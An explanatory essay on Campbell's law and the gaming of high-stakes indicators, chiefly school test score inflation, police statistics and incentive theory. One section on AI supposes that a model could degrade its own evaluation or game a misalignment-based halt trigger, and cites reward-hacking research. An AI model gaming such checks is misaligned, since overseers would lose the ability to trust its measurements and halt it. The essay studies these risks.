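# Campbell's law and indicators with heavy consequences, from school tests to a halt trigger for misaligned AI

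## What Campbell's law says and where it came from

According to Campbell's law, the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to track. A familiar example is a school that loses money or staff when its test scores fall. Its teachers have a reason to raise the scores by the quickest route, which may involve little teaching.

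An *indicator* is a number used to stand for something hard to observe directly, as a test score stands for learning. Its *stakes* are what the people being measured gain or lose depending on its value. *Gaming* means improving the indicator without improving what it stands for, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. A teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets after the exam is gaming the score, and so is one who drops a month of science to drill last year's questions, though nobody would be fired for the drilling.

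Campbell's law is named after Donald T. Campbell, an American social psychologist who studied how governments can find out whether their programmes work. He stated it near the end of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a long survey of that problem. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974. Just before turning to indicators, he explained that officials who resist evaluation can sabotage a study, and will try to "if their own careers and interests are at stake". He discussed indicators next because some of them, such as the US unemployment and cost-of-living figures, had already become a regular part of political decisions. He thought it useful to regard them as something like votes in an election.

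Campbell called his conclusion "pessimistic laws", in the plural, and the single sentence that people quote does contain two. Both concern what happens as a quantitative indicator is used more "for social decision-making". The first is about the number itself: "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is about the school, police station or factory being measured: "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes" behind the number. The two kinds of damage often occur together, but not always. Proving that a figure is accurate doesn't show what people did to produce it.

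### The evidence Campbell gave

Campbell wrote that he took his evidence seriously "although it is predominantly anecdotal". Nearly all of it comes from other people's studies, and he offers no measurements of his own.

Campbell began with two counts in Chicago, the vote and the census. The vote had elaborate precautions, while the census had few, and anyone could have evaded them easily. Yet people in the region were suspicious of the vote totals and widely trusted the census, even though it missed many young Black men. Campbell believed this difference in trust was justified. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. For decades politicians had even neglected the constitutional requirement to redraw electoral districts after each census. The precautions around voting are themselves a sign of the pressure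 on it. In *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, a paper he wrote in 1971, Campbell had described voting procedure as a long accumulation of features, each of which corrected some earlier problem. Still, the Chicago example compares only the reputations of the two counts, and he gives no estimate of how many ballots were false. The undercount of young Black men also shows that an indicator without stakes can be wrong even when nobody is trying to distort it.

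Campbell's police example drew on a 1966 book by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Some departments came under public and administrative pressure when their "clearance rate", the proportion of crimes they solved, was low. Officers could leave a complaint unrecorded, or wait to record it until they had solved the case, and this was hard to check because no independent record of complaints existed. Plea-bargaining, in which a prosecutor and a prisoner agree on a charge and a punishment in return for a guilty plea, also distorted the rate. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which raised the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar had not committed them. The rate was then false, the sentence was wrong, and the police had no further reason to look for the real burglars. According to studies Campbell cited,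 the main effect of President Nixon's crackdown on crime was also to corrupt the crime figures, as police left crimes unrecorded or moved them into less serious categories.

The process can go wrong even if nobody falsifies anything. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, they held quick interviews that did little for the people looking for work. When the office counted job placements instead, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help, though every placement counted may have been real.

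In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, private contractors used teaching machines and individual lessons in schools to help children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's achievement-test score rose, and they were found to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, which they had delivered. Most people thought this scandalous, though Campbell noted that people still debated the milder practice of tutoring pupils on similar items from other tests. He thought achievement tests may work well as indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but stop working when the scores become the aim.

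He also passed on rumours of subtler tricks in such programmes. One was to give the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Another was to enrol only the pupils who had scored lowest. Some of the lowest scorers have merely had a bad day, so as a group they tend to do better on a second test whatever anyone teaches them, an effect called regression to the mean. The federal Office of Economic Opportunity ran its own experiment with contracts of this kind in the 1970–71 school year. Gramlich (1975), in *Educational Performance Contracting*, reports the official finding that the companies did not seem to teach better than the public schools, and notes that much controversy over method followed.

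The Soviet example has something the Chicago one lacks, a before and an after. Campbell relied on two American studies from the 1950s. Before planners set production goals, the money value of a factory's output, its total weight and the number of items were all useful summaries of productivity. Each of them went bad as an official goal:

| Official goal | What factories did |
|---|---|
| Money value of output | Made one product only, to avoid stopping for retooling |
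| Total weight | Made their heaviest item, such as the largest nails |
| Number of items | Made their easiest item, such as the smallest nails |

The country ended up with goods it did not need and a shortage of the ones it did. The nails are an illustration, and Campbell names no real factory. But the example shows the difference between his two laws clearly, because a factory could report its tonnage honestly and still make the wrong things.

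His last example, the body count in Vietnam, began as a reform. Early in the war, the American and South Vietnamese militaries issued estimates of enemy casualties that were unverifiable and unbelievably large. These were replaced by a count of only the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield, which would understate the total but could be checked. The military then began to rate battalions and other units by this count, so having bodies to count became a goal alongside or instead of older ones such as controlling territory. Higher officers passed the pressure down to field commanders, in a guerrilla war where it was often unclear who was a combatant. Campbell even explained the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers, as Lieutenant Calley "getting bodies to count for the weekly effectiveness report". He presents no evidence about Calley's motives,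 and this is the weakest inference in the paper. The earlier part of the example is more convincing. The military had picked this indicator because it was conservative and could be checked, but it was still corrupted once careers depended on it.

### A tendency, and what Campbell wanted studied

Something went wrong in almost all of these cases, which is why Campbell knew about them, so they cannot show how often or how badly indicators with stakes become corrupted. By writing "more subject" and "more apt", he claimed that the pressure grows with use but left open whether it prevails in a given case. He claimed the laws "at least for the U.S. scene", though the Soviet studies led him to suspect that the problem was universal.

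In the 1971 paper, Campbell had written that records under public scrutiny "may be better kept, or more defensively and biasedly kept". He proposed an experiment to find out. Researchers would visit half of the government agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago and copy their records under freedom-of-information law. A year later, they would compare the quality of those records with records from the agencies they had not visited. He conceded that the study might seem foolish, but thought it equally foolish to assume that officials record everything promptly and without error.

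By 1976 Campbell had a more definite plan, in which researchers would study how corruption comes to light and then build whatever exposes it into the system. In Texarkana an outside evaluator had uncovered the teaching of test answers, and in a later contracting study in Seattle the teachers' union acted as watchdog. Campbell also wanted researchers to study how institutions produce the indicators that "seem relatively immune to distortion", such as the census and the cost-of-living index. Like many others, he assumed that several imperfect indicators would work better than one, though he acknowledged that an early critic of performance measures had doubted this.

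Of Campbell's two examples of immunity, the cost-of-living index is the stronger. By his own account, the census in Chicago had stayed accurate because nobody had much reason to distort it, so we can learn little from it about how to protect a number that people do want to distort. The cost-of-living index was already regularly used in political decisions, and it still seemed sound. If it was, something other than a lack of motive to distort it was protecting it.

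### Goodhart's law

Campbell's law differs from Goodhart's law, though people often treat them as the same. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces Goodhart's law to a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to steer by the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure that had most steadily followed national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart concluded that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation. His law is about a correlation between two quantities that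 breaks down when policy tries to control one of them, even if the money-supply figure remains accurate. Campbell was concerned with the people who produce the figure and with what happens to their work. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and blurs this difference. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) think that Campbell arguably came first.

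### From vote counts to AI models

Developers train an AI model by adjusting the numbers inside it, over a very large amount of data, until its output scores well on a measure they chose. *Misalignment* is when a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, including deceiving them. A *halt trigger* is a finding, agreed in advance, that obliges developers to stop training more capable models. One proposal is to use signs of misalignment as the trigger.

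Such a trigger would be an indicator with very high stakes, because a company that set it off would have to stop work on its next product, perhaps while competitors carried on. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how regulators, including those behind the European Union's AI Act, already rely increasingly on models' scores on standard tests. Unlike ballots or nails, an AI system might also interfere with its own measurement. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses Campbell's name for the case where an AI system is capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself, and Goodhart's for the case where a system only shifts its effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers. The paper offers its claims about the first case as conjectures.

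People distrusted the Chicago vote count despite every precaution, but they believed the census. Campbell's explanation was that little depended on the census. A halt trigger could not earn trust for that reason, because a great deal would depend on it from the first day. The cost-of-living index is a more hopeful precedent.

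## Working out in advance how an indicator could be gamed

Anyone who has to rely on an indicator with stakes can start, before any data arrive, by listing every way people could game it. They can then use each entry to identify a record to inspect or a rule to tighten. In schools, police forces and hospitals, most entries fall into five types: people shift their effort to whatever the indicator measures, pick easy cases, reclassify or leave out awkward ones, falsify records, or behave well only while somebody is measuring.

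### The five routes

Shifting effort towards what is measured rarely breaks a rule, and it can look like good management. In *Holding Accountability to Account*, Rothstein (2008) collected evidence from medicine, policing and job training for people who were designing incentives for American schools. A federal law, No Child Left Behind, judged schools on maths and reading scores. Schools responded by giving less time to science, art, music and physical education, and within maths and reading they favoured the basic skills that are easiest to test. When a critic suggested that good teachers could avoid any loss by working the other subjects into maths and reading, Rothstein answered that a successful incentive redirects attention to whatever earns the reward, as intended.

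People can also raise an indicator now by skipping work that matters later. V. F. Ridgway, the early critic whose doubts Campbell acknowledged, described factory managers who neglected repairs and maintenance while they chased monthly production records. The case is from his 1956 article on performance measures, as summarised by the accounting professor James R. Martin.

Ridgway also described a law enforcement agency that gave its investigators a quota of eight cases a month. Near the end of the month they picked quick, easy cases to reach eight, while more urgent but harder ones waited. Rothstein suggests that schools that can choose their pupils may do something similar, by admitting the children from a disadvantaged group who are least likely to fail. This practice, known as cream-skimming, is hard to spot when the official categories are broad.

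A school can also raise its average by keeping its weakest pupils from taking the test. Rothstein lists several ways to do this. The school can make them repeat the grade before the tested one, encourage them to stay at home that day, or suspend them for a real or invented offence. It can also move pupils into or out of groups that were judged separately under the law, such as special education, depending on where their scores help most or hurt least.

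Indicators measured in money can be gamed too. *Why Strong Rewards in Government and Nonprofit Programs Don't Work* (Weisbrod, 2025) describes an Illinois rule under which a nonprofit hospital kept its property tax exemption only if its charity care cost more than the tax would have. Each hospital reported its own figure and had considerable freedom in calculating it, which Weisbrod calls an invitation to over-report. But Provena Covenant Medical Center, the hospital in his example, reported $831,724 of charity care against a tax bill of nearly $1.1 million and lost its exemption. The case shows that hospitals had an opportunity to over-report, and gives no evidence that Provena did.

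Outright falsification is easier to define. *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (Smith, 1995) separates it from creative reporting, where the rules leave some choice about how to record an event. Smith expects more fraud where outside auditors can see less. According to Weisbrod, police patrols in at least one large American city reported fewer stops of people from racial minorities than they had made. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes answers to questions on the statewide tests to improve her own performance rating.

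Accurate records can also mislead, if people change their behaviour while they are being watched. In the 1920s, workers at the Hawthorne factory apparently worked harder when researchers made the lights brighter, and also when they made them dimmer. Rothstein points out that these workers' pay and job security didn't depend on the results. People with something at stake have more reason to change how they behave when observed. An audit of the records won't reveal this, because the records are accurate, so somebody has to observe people when they don't expect to be measured.

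### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

A target, meaning a level that an organisation has to reach, creates particular temptations. The political scientist Christopher Hood distinguished three, and Business of Government (2013) describes each in one line.

- The *ratchet effect* is holding back for fear that a good result will raise the next target. A school manager who cuts costs sharply this year, to take an example from Smith, may have to beat that lower figure next year.
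- The *threshold effect* is doing enough to meet the target and no more. A school judged by its pass rate, for instance, gains nothing by helping a pupil who is already sure to pass.
- *Output distortion* is meeting the target at the expense of something else that matters. There were claims that patients sat in ambulances outside British hospitals because the waiting-time target covered only the time after they came in.

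A designer who looks only for inflated figures will miss the ratchet effect, because it makes the number look worse than it could. Smith suggests judging managers against benchmarks that don't depend on their own past results, and keeping managers a little uncertain about which indicator will count.

Thresholds also change who gets help. Rothstein describes teachers concentrating on "bubble" pupils, who are just below the pass mark and could soon cross it. Pupils who have already passed may get less help, and perhaps also those who are far behind.

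An obvious response is to measure more things, as Campbell favoured. Ridgway thought this left each worker to guess whether a gain on one measure was worth a loss on another. Combining the measures into one weighted score settles that question, but Ridgway reported low morale and antagonism between crews when the US Air Force used such a score. A research note with the same title as his article, *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements*, highlights his warning that people are likely to read even a measure kept purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. An unrewarded measure may therefore still influence behaviour, though probably less than a rewarded one.

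### Rewarding one task among several

Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to know why so many employers pay fixed wages, even where they could measure output and their workers would respond to a bonus. Earlier theory had mostly treated the worker as having one task, in which case a bonus increases effort and its main drawback is that the worker bears the risk of bad results that aren't their fault. When a worker has several tasks, a bonus also affects how they divide their attention among them.

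They use teaching as an example. A teacher works on basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and on higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The employer can pay only for the test score. Writing *b* for the reward per point, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best reward is:

b = (V₁ − V₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

V₁ and V₂ measure how much the employer values a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each task becomes when the teacher does more of the other, and it is positive when the two compete. The teacher's dislike of risk is r, and σ² is the amount of random error in the test.

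The top line matters most. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort the teacher takes from the unmeasured task for each extra unit put into the measured one. Multiplying it by V₂ gives the loss, and subtracting that from V₁ gives the net value of drawing the teacher towards the test. If the tasks compete strongly and higher-order thinking is worth a lot, the net value can fall to zero or below, and then there is no case for a reward, however accurate the test. If the tasks help each other, so that C₁₂ is negative, the best reward is higher than it would be for basic skills alone.

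Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme result concerns a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing without them. The model assumes that the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee, and finds an hour spent on punctuality exactly as tiring as an hour spent on courtesy and detail. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all of the contractor's attention to it, so the owner does best to pay a fixed fee, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another possible reason why home contracts seldom include such bonuses, which is that owners often change the design halfway through and the deadline would lapse.

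So they recommend weak incentives where an important part of the job is hard to measure and competes for attention with the part that is easy to measure. They add that an employer can avoid the problem by monitoring quality as well as quantity, or by putting the measurable tasks in a separate job and attaching strong rewards only to that job.

Weisbrod makes a similar case for public services, and his leading example is US federal judges. They hold office for life, and every judge at the same level of court earns the same salary, however well they perform. He thinks this can be efficient because much of what makes a good judge is hard to measure. The arrangement has lasted since 1789, but nobody has compared it with performance pay for the same judges, so we can't conclude that performance pay would be worse.

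Weak incentives have a drawback too, since people may do less of the measurable work. Rothstein says he documents only the harms of performance incentives because education policymakers already accepted the benefits. He notes that managers in health care and job training sometimes weighed both and kept their incentive schemes. In *Performance indicators*, a report by a working party of British statisticians, Bird, Cox and colleagues (2005) also judge that performance monitoring is broadly productive when done well and can be destructive when done badly.

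### A worked illustration

Holmstrom and Milgrom add in a footnote that an agent who can manipulate the measure creates the same kind of problem as random error. The best incentive then balances the waste from manipulation against the extra genuine work. An invented model with simple numbers, which nobody has fitted to data, illustrates how this happens.

Suppose that a school's score rises by

s = x + y

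where x is real improvement and y raises the test score and nothing else. In other words, y is *score inflation*, the part of a rise in scores that doesn't reflect a rise in what the test is meant to measure. Real improvement costs the school x²/2 in effort, and gaming costs y²/(2k). The number k says how cheap gaming is. At k = 1 the two are equally costly, and a larger k makes gaming cheaper.

If the school earns a reward b for each point, it keeps adding real improvement until the effort of adding a little more equals the reward for it, which happens at x = b. The same reasoning gives y = kb, so the real share of the gain is 1/(1+k). At k = 2 and a reward of 3 per point, the score goes up by 9, of which 3 is real. Doubling the reward doubles both parts and leaves the real share at a third.

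Suppose that each unit of real improvement is worth 1 to society and that gaming is pure waste. The gain to society is then b − b²/2 − kb²/2, which is largest when the reward b is 1/(1+k). If gaming were impossible, the best reward would be 1, but at k = 2 it is only a third. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, with a single task of the same value and cost, the best reward is 1/(1 + rσ²), so k lowers the best reward in the same way as rσ², the penalty for random error, does in theirs.

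If the school instead has to reach a pass mark, let D be the gap between its present score and the mark. The lowest-cost way to close the gap uses the same split, with x = D/(1+k) and y = kD/(1+k), and costs D²/(2(1+k)). With a gap of 9 and k = 2, the school makes 3 points of real improvement at a total cost of 13.5. Closing the gap through real improvement alone would cost 40.5.

When schools are rewarded per point, real improvement stays at b even if they can game the indicator, whatever the value of k. Under a pass mark, each gamed point replaces a real one, except at schools so far behind that an honest pass isn't worth the effort. If passing is worth 20 to a school with a gap of 9, the school would give up if it couldn't game but would try if it could, so gaming brings 3 points of real improvement that would not otherwise have happened. Either way, nobody goes beyond the mark, so results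 collect exactly on it. A pile-up just on the safe side of a threshold is called *bunching*. A halt trigger would be a threshold of this kind, since a developer would need only to stay on the safe side of it.

In the model, gaming does no harm beyond the wasted effort, whereas suspending a weak pupil on test day harms the pupil. Nobody in the model gets caught, and adding an audit would change the results. The value of k is constant, although people probably get better at gaming with practice. The largest omission is competition between x and y. In the model, an hour spent drilling old test questions makes real teaching no harder, which is the opposite of what Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed about the contractor.

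### When the two efforts compete

To put competition in, keep k = 2 and add (2/3)xy to the school's costs, so that more of either effort makes the other more tiring. Suppose also that the teachers value teaching for its own sake, at 1 per unit of real improvement, and would do some of it with no reward at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom make a similar assumption about teachers. The school's best choices then change with the reward like this:

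| Reward per point (b) | Real improvement (x) | Gaming (y) | Rise in score (s) | Real improvement if the efforts did not compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

When the reward is 2 or less, the school doesn't game at all, because the extra strain on real teaching would outweigh the gain from even a little gaming. Above 2, gaming becomes worthwhile. It makes real teaching more tiring, so the school does less real teaching, which makes gaming easier still. Between rewards of 2 and 3, the score doubles while real improvement falls from 3 to 0.

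The collapse is this sudden because the two efforts compete strongly. If the added cost were less than (1/2)xy, real improvement would keep rising with the reward, only more slowly than before. Whether high stakes only inflate a score or also damage the work behind it therefore depends on how strongly the efforts compete. The score rises in both cases, so we can't tell from it which is happening.

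Estimating x requires a *second measure* of the same thing, with few or no stakes attached. In the simpler model, if the official score rises by 9 and the second measure by 3, then k is 2. This estimate is valid only if the second measure covers the same skills and the gaming doesn't raise it too.

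## School tests: checking score gains against a second test

Since about 1990, researchers in the United States have compared gains on schools' official tests with gains on tests that teachers had no reason to prepare pupils for. The official gains have usually been larger. This is because a test is only a sample of a subject. The maths test that Texas gave its fifth-graders in 1997, for example, had 52 questions. Parents care about those questions because a pupil who can answer most of them can probably answer many others. This stops being true if teachers concentrate on the kinds of question on the test.

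Daniel Koretz, a Harvard education professor, explains in Education Week (2008) that people can inflate a test's scores only if its content, format, style or scoring is somewhat predictable, which it usually is. The contractors in Texarkana taught the actual answers, but a teacher who has seen several past tests can raise scores in a similar way without breaking any rule.

Suppose a maths course has 100 topics, the test always draws on the same 40, and pupils know half the material in every topic. Teachers then move time from the other 60 topics to those 40. Pupils now know 70 per cent of the material in the tested topics and 45 per cent in the rest. The test score rises by 20 points, but pupils' knowledge of the whole course rises only from 50 to 55 per cent. Three-quarters of the gain is score inflation, although every correct answer is genuine. Scores on a second test that drew on all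 100 topics would rise by 5 points.

Aligning the test with the curriculum, so that teaching to the test means teaching the right things, is a common remedy, but it does not by itself prevent score inflation. In the example, all 40 tested topics belong to the course, yet neglecting the other 60 still inflates the score. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores*, advises policymakers not to rely on alignment alone.

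### Giving an old test again

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for this kind of inflation in a large, poor urban school district. The district agreed to take part only if the researchers didn't name it. Another district had pulled out weeks before the testing because of the political risk.

The district used ordinary commercial multiple-choice tests and published each school's median score. Until 1986 it had used one that the researchers called Test C, and then it switched to Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. They reported scores as grade equivalents, which express a score as a point in the school career of a typical pupil. The national average for a third-grader in spring is 3.7, and each tenth is about a month of schooling. In maths, the median school scored as follows:

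| Year | Test | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Test C, then the official test | 4.25 |
| 1987 | Test B, newly official | 3.7 |
| 1990 | Test B, still official | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Test C, given by the researchers | 3.83 |

The median school's official score fell by about half a year when the test changed and had recovered by 1990. Its score on Test C, however, was about four months lower in 1990 than in 1986. Part of the 1986 score had probably come from preparation for Test C, and the effect wore off once teachers had a different test to prepare for.

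The gap between the two tests in 1990 was larger than the table suggests. A grade equivalent depends on a national sample of pupils, and the publisher drew the sample for Test C seven years before the one for Test B. With a newer sample, the median school's Test C score falls to 3.7, six months below its official score. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower.

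The gap had other possible explanations. Pupils may not try hard on a test that doesn't count, so the researchers also gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions in the same style. Those pupils' median scores were within two percentile points of their official ones in reading, maths and vocabulary. The district's population might have changed, but the share of minority pupils in the typical school had hardly moved. Test C might have suited these pupils less well, so the researchers wrote another test that matched Test B in content but included open-ended questions. They used two other districts to put it on the same scale as Test B, to allow for its harder format. In maths, pupils at the 61st percentile on Test B scored at the 46th on the new test.

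The results for reading were less consistent. The median school's reading score on Test C fell by about four months between 1986 and 1990, but its 1990 scores on Test B and Test C were about the same. Official reading scores had risen by only a month since the district adopted Test B, so there was little gain that could have been inflated. The study covered one grade in one district, and the researchers called their findings preliminary.

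### Kentucky, Texas and the national test

States already have a second measure in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of a sample of pupils in each state. NAEP produces no scores for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher gains little by preparing a class for it. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover more of a subject than a test whose questions every pupil must answer. Trained administrators give it instead of the class teacher, although in the state samples they may be local district staff.

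KIRIS, Kentucky's own test in the 1990s, aimed at much the same skills as NAEP, so scores on the two tests should have moved more or less together. But according to Koretz, as reported by Cech (2008) in *Testing Expert Sees ‘Illusions of Progress’ Under NCLB*, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS and fell slightly on NAEP between 1992 and 1994. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, asked Kentucky teachers about the first gains in their schools. The teachers credited test preparation and familiarity with the test much more than better knowledge or skills.

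Kentucky's NAEP scores had risen too by 1998, when it was one of only three states whose fourth-grade reading scores were significantly higher than in both 1992 and 1994 (Hoff and Manzo, 1999). However, NAEP had left out some Kentucky pupils with disabilities, which could have raised the average. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) describes how a researcher checked this using similar pupils' KIRIS scores and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. The Lexington Institute's *Can Americans Trust Their National Report Card?* objects that many of the excluded pupils had KIRIS read aloud to them, which NAEP doesn't allow, so their scores were poor evidence of reading ability. The check was also circular, because Koretz had used NAEP to show that KIRIS scores were inflated, and this researcher used KIRIS to defend NAEP. The 1998 gain may have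 been real, but this was a weak way to confirm it.

Gains on the Texas state test, known as TAAS, were so large that people called them the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass TAAS to graduate from high school, and their scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared gains on TAAS with gains on NAEP, using standard deviations, a unit based on how widely pupils' scores are spread. For comparison, moving children into small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25 standard deviations.

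Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores on the national test, NAEP, rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On the state test, TAAS, they rose by between 0.31 and 0.49, depending on the group. If NAEP measured all the real improvement, more than half of the TAAS gain was inflation. NAEP probably missed some of it, because TAAS followed the Texas curriculum and NAEP didn't, so pupils may have learned things that only TAAS measured.

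The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between Black and white pupils. On NAEP, the gap in fourth-grade reading was about one standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On TAAS, the gap had narrowed substantially, to about half its size on NAEP. Teachers in low-scoring schools, which tend to have more poor and minority pupils, reported preparing for the test more often, which could narrow the gap in scores without narrowing the gap in reading ability. Klein and his colleagues also considered whether TAAS was too easy for some pupils. If the strongest pupils, who were more often white, had already reached the top of the scale, the others would appear to catch up.

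The researchers did find some improvement. Texas fourth-graders' maths scores on NAEP rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, much more than scores in the rest of the country. Eighth-grade maths rose only slightly faster than elsewhere, and fourth-grade reading was unremarkable. The researchers didn't establish why TAAS scores rose so much more than NAEP scores, though they thought narrow preparation was a plausible cause. Texas released the questions after each test, and the next year's test looked much the same. Some schools hired outside contractors to prepare pupils for it.

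Klein and his colleagues also compared scores from 20 Texas schools, where about 2,000 fifth-graders took TAAS and, a few weeks later, three tests that didn't count. Schools that did well on one uncounted test generally did well on the others, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). The correlations between schools' TAAS scores and their scores on the uncounted tests were between −0.07 and 0.21. TAAS scores also had almost no relationship with poverty, while scores on the other tests fell steeply as poverty rose.

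This is weak evidence about Texas as a whole. The 20 schools were all in one part of the state, and the researchers acknowledged that they hadn't chosen them to be representative. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* replies that across all Texas schools, TAAS scores do fall as poverty rises, as one would expect. The statewide comparison with NAEP doesn't depend on those 20 schools.

Comparisons like these should use average scores, as Klein and his colleagues did, because pass rates can mislead. If scores follow a bell curve and every pupil improves by 0.1 standard deviations, the pass rate rises by 4 percentage points when the pass mark is at the average, but by only about 1.4 when it is 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Two tests with different pass marks could therefore seem to disagree even if pupils had improved equally on both. In *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and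 Low-Stakes Trends*, Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008) warn that comparisons between state tests and NAEP often confuse real differences in trend with the effects of the chosen pass mark or scale.

### How much noise the second measure contains

The comparisons so far assume that NAEP is accurate. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) tested how far that is justified, using grade 4 and 8 reading and maths scores from every state and Washington, DC. They included a state only when its test and pass marks stayed the same from one NAEP year to the next, and left out the change from 2019 to 2022 because of the pandemic. That gave them 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024.

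State test scores rose on average by 0.060 standard deviations every two years, and NAEP scores by 0.014. Since 2015, state scores have risen by 0.041 while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.008. The gap is about 0.05 in both cases, roughly half of what earlier studies found in selected states in the 1990s and 2000s. The paper doesn't attribute the gap to score inflation, since state tests could also be a better match than NAEP for what the state's schools teach.

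NAEP's weakness is its small samples, typically about 1,750 pupils for each state, subject and grade, whereas state tests cover nearly everyone. The estimated reliability of two-year NAEP trends is 0.49, so about half of the variation between states in those trends is error. Since 2015 the estimated reliability has been only 0.38.

The typical error in a single state's two-year NAEP change since 2015 is 0.046 standard deviations, almost as large as the average gap between state and NAEP trends. An average-sized gap in one state over two years may therefore be due only to chance in the NAEP sample. The average over hundreds of comparisons is much more reliable. The Texas gaps in fourth-grade reading, roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations over four years, also look too large to be explained by sampling error.

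The paper gives two sets of figures for the correlation between the true trends on the two tests. The abstract gives 0.47 since 2009 and 0.61 since 2015, while the introduction gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9. The abstract's figures assume that state tests have no error from linking, the process of putting each year's new questions on the same scale as last year's. State testing programmes don't publish that error, so the researchers tried several plausible amounts. The largest raised the correlation since 2015 from 0.61 to 0.87. The introduction's range therefore covers only the years since 2015, and 0.61 is best read as its low end.

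An inflated indicator can still be useful if somebody has measured how it relates to a second one. To predict a state's NAEP change, the researchers start from the average NAEP change and add a fraction of the difference between the state's gain on its own test and the average state gain. Since 2015 that fraction has been about 0.22. For example, if a state's scores rise by 0.14, about 0.10 more than average, its predicted NAEP change is −0.008 + 0.22 × 0.10, or about 0.014. These predictions have a typical error of 0.025, smaller than the error in the NAEP result itself. But the method pulls every state towards the average, so it would understate both exceptional teaching and exceptional gaming. It also works only if the old relationship still holds, and only new NAEP results can show whether it does.

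### Favoured pupils and altered answers

A second test can miss some distortions. reardon and colleagues list concentrating on particular pupils and cheating among the possible reasons for the gap between state and NAEP trends. Researchers have found both practices by analysing the official scores themselves.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach compared Chicago pupils who took tests after new accountability rules came in with earlier pupils who had similar past scores. Better teaching for everyone should have produced gains at every level, but pupils in the middle of the range, near the pass mark, gained while the weakest gained little or nothing. The middle pupils may really have learned more, in which case a second test would confirm their gains. An average on either test would still hide how little the weakest gained, so the check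 has to compare gains by pupils' starting level.

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for teachers in Chicago who changed their pupils' answers. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, when the pupils had a different teacher, and whose answers formed unlikely patterns. For example, many pupils might give the same run of answers to hard questions late in the test, or miss easy questions and get difficult ones right.

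A shared run of answers is suspicious because two pupils who are guessing on six questions with four options each have only a 1 in 4,096 chance of giving the same six answers. But classmates don't guess at random, and they may have learned the same wrong method from their teacher, so an investigator needs to compare their answers with those of similar pupils in other classes. Requiring both signs also protects good teachers, whose pupils should keep most of what they gained.

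Jacob and Levitt concluded that serious cheating occurred in a small minority of classrooms and became more common when the stakes rose. Chicago's school district then retested some classes under closer supervision. Scores fell sharply in the classes Jacob and Levitt had suspected of cheating, while classes with large gains and normal answer patterns kept most of those gains. The retest matters because answer patterns alone are circumstantial evidence of cheating.

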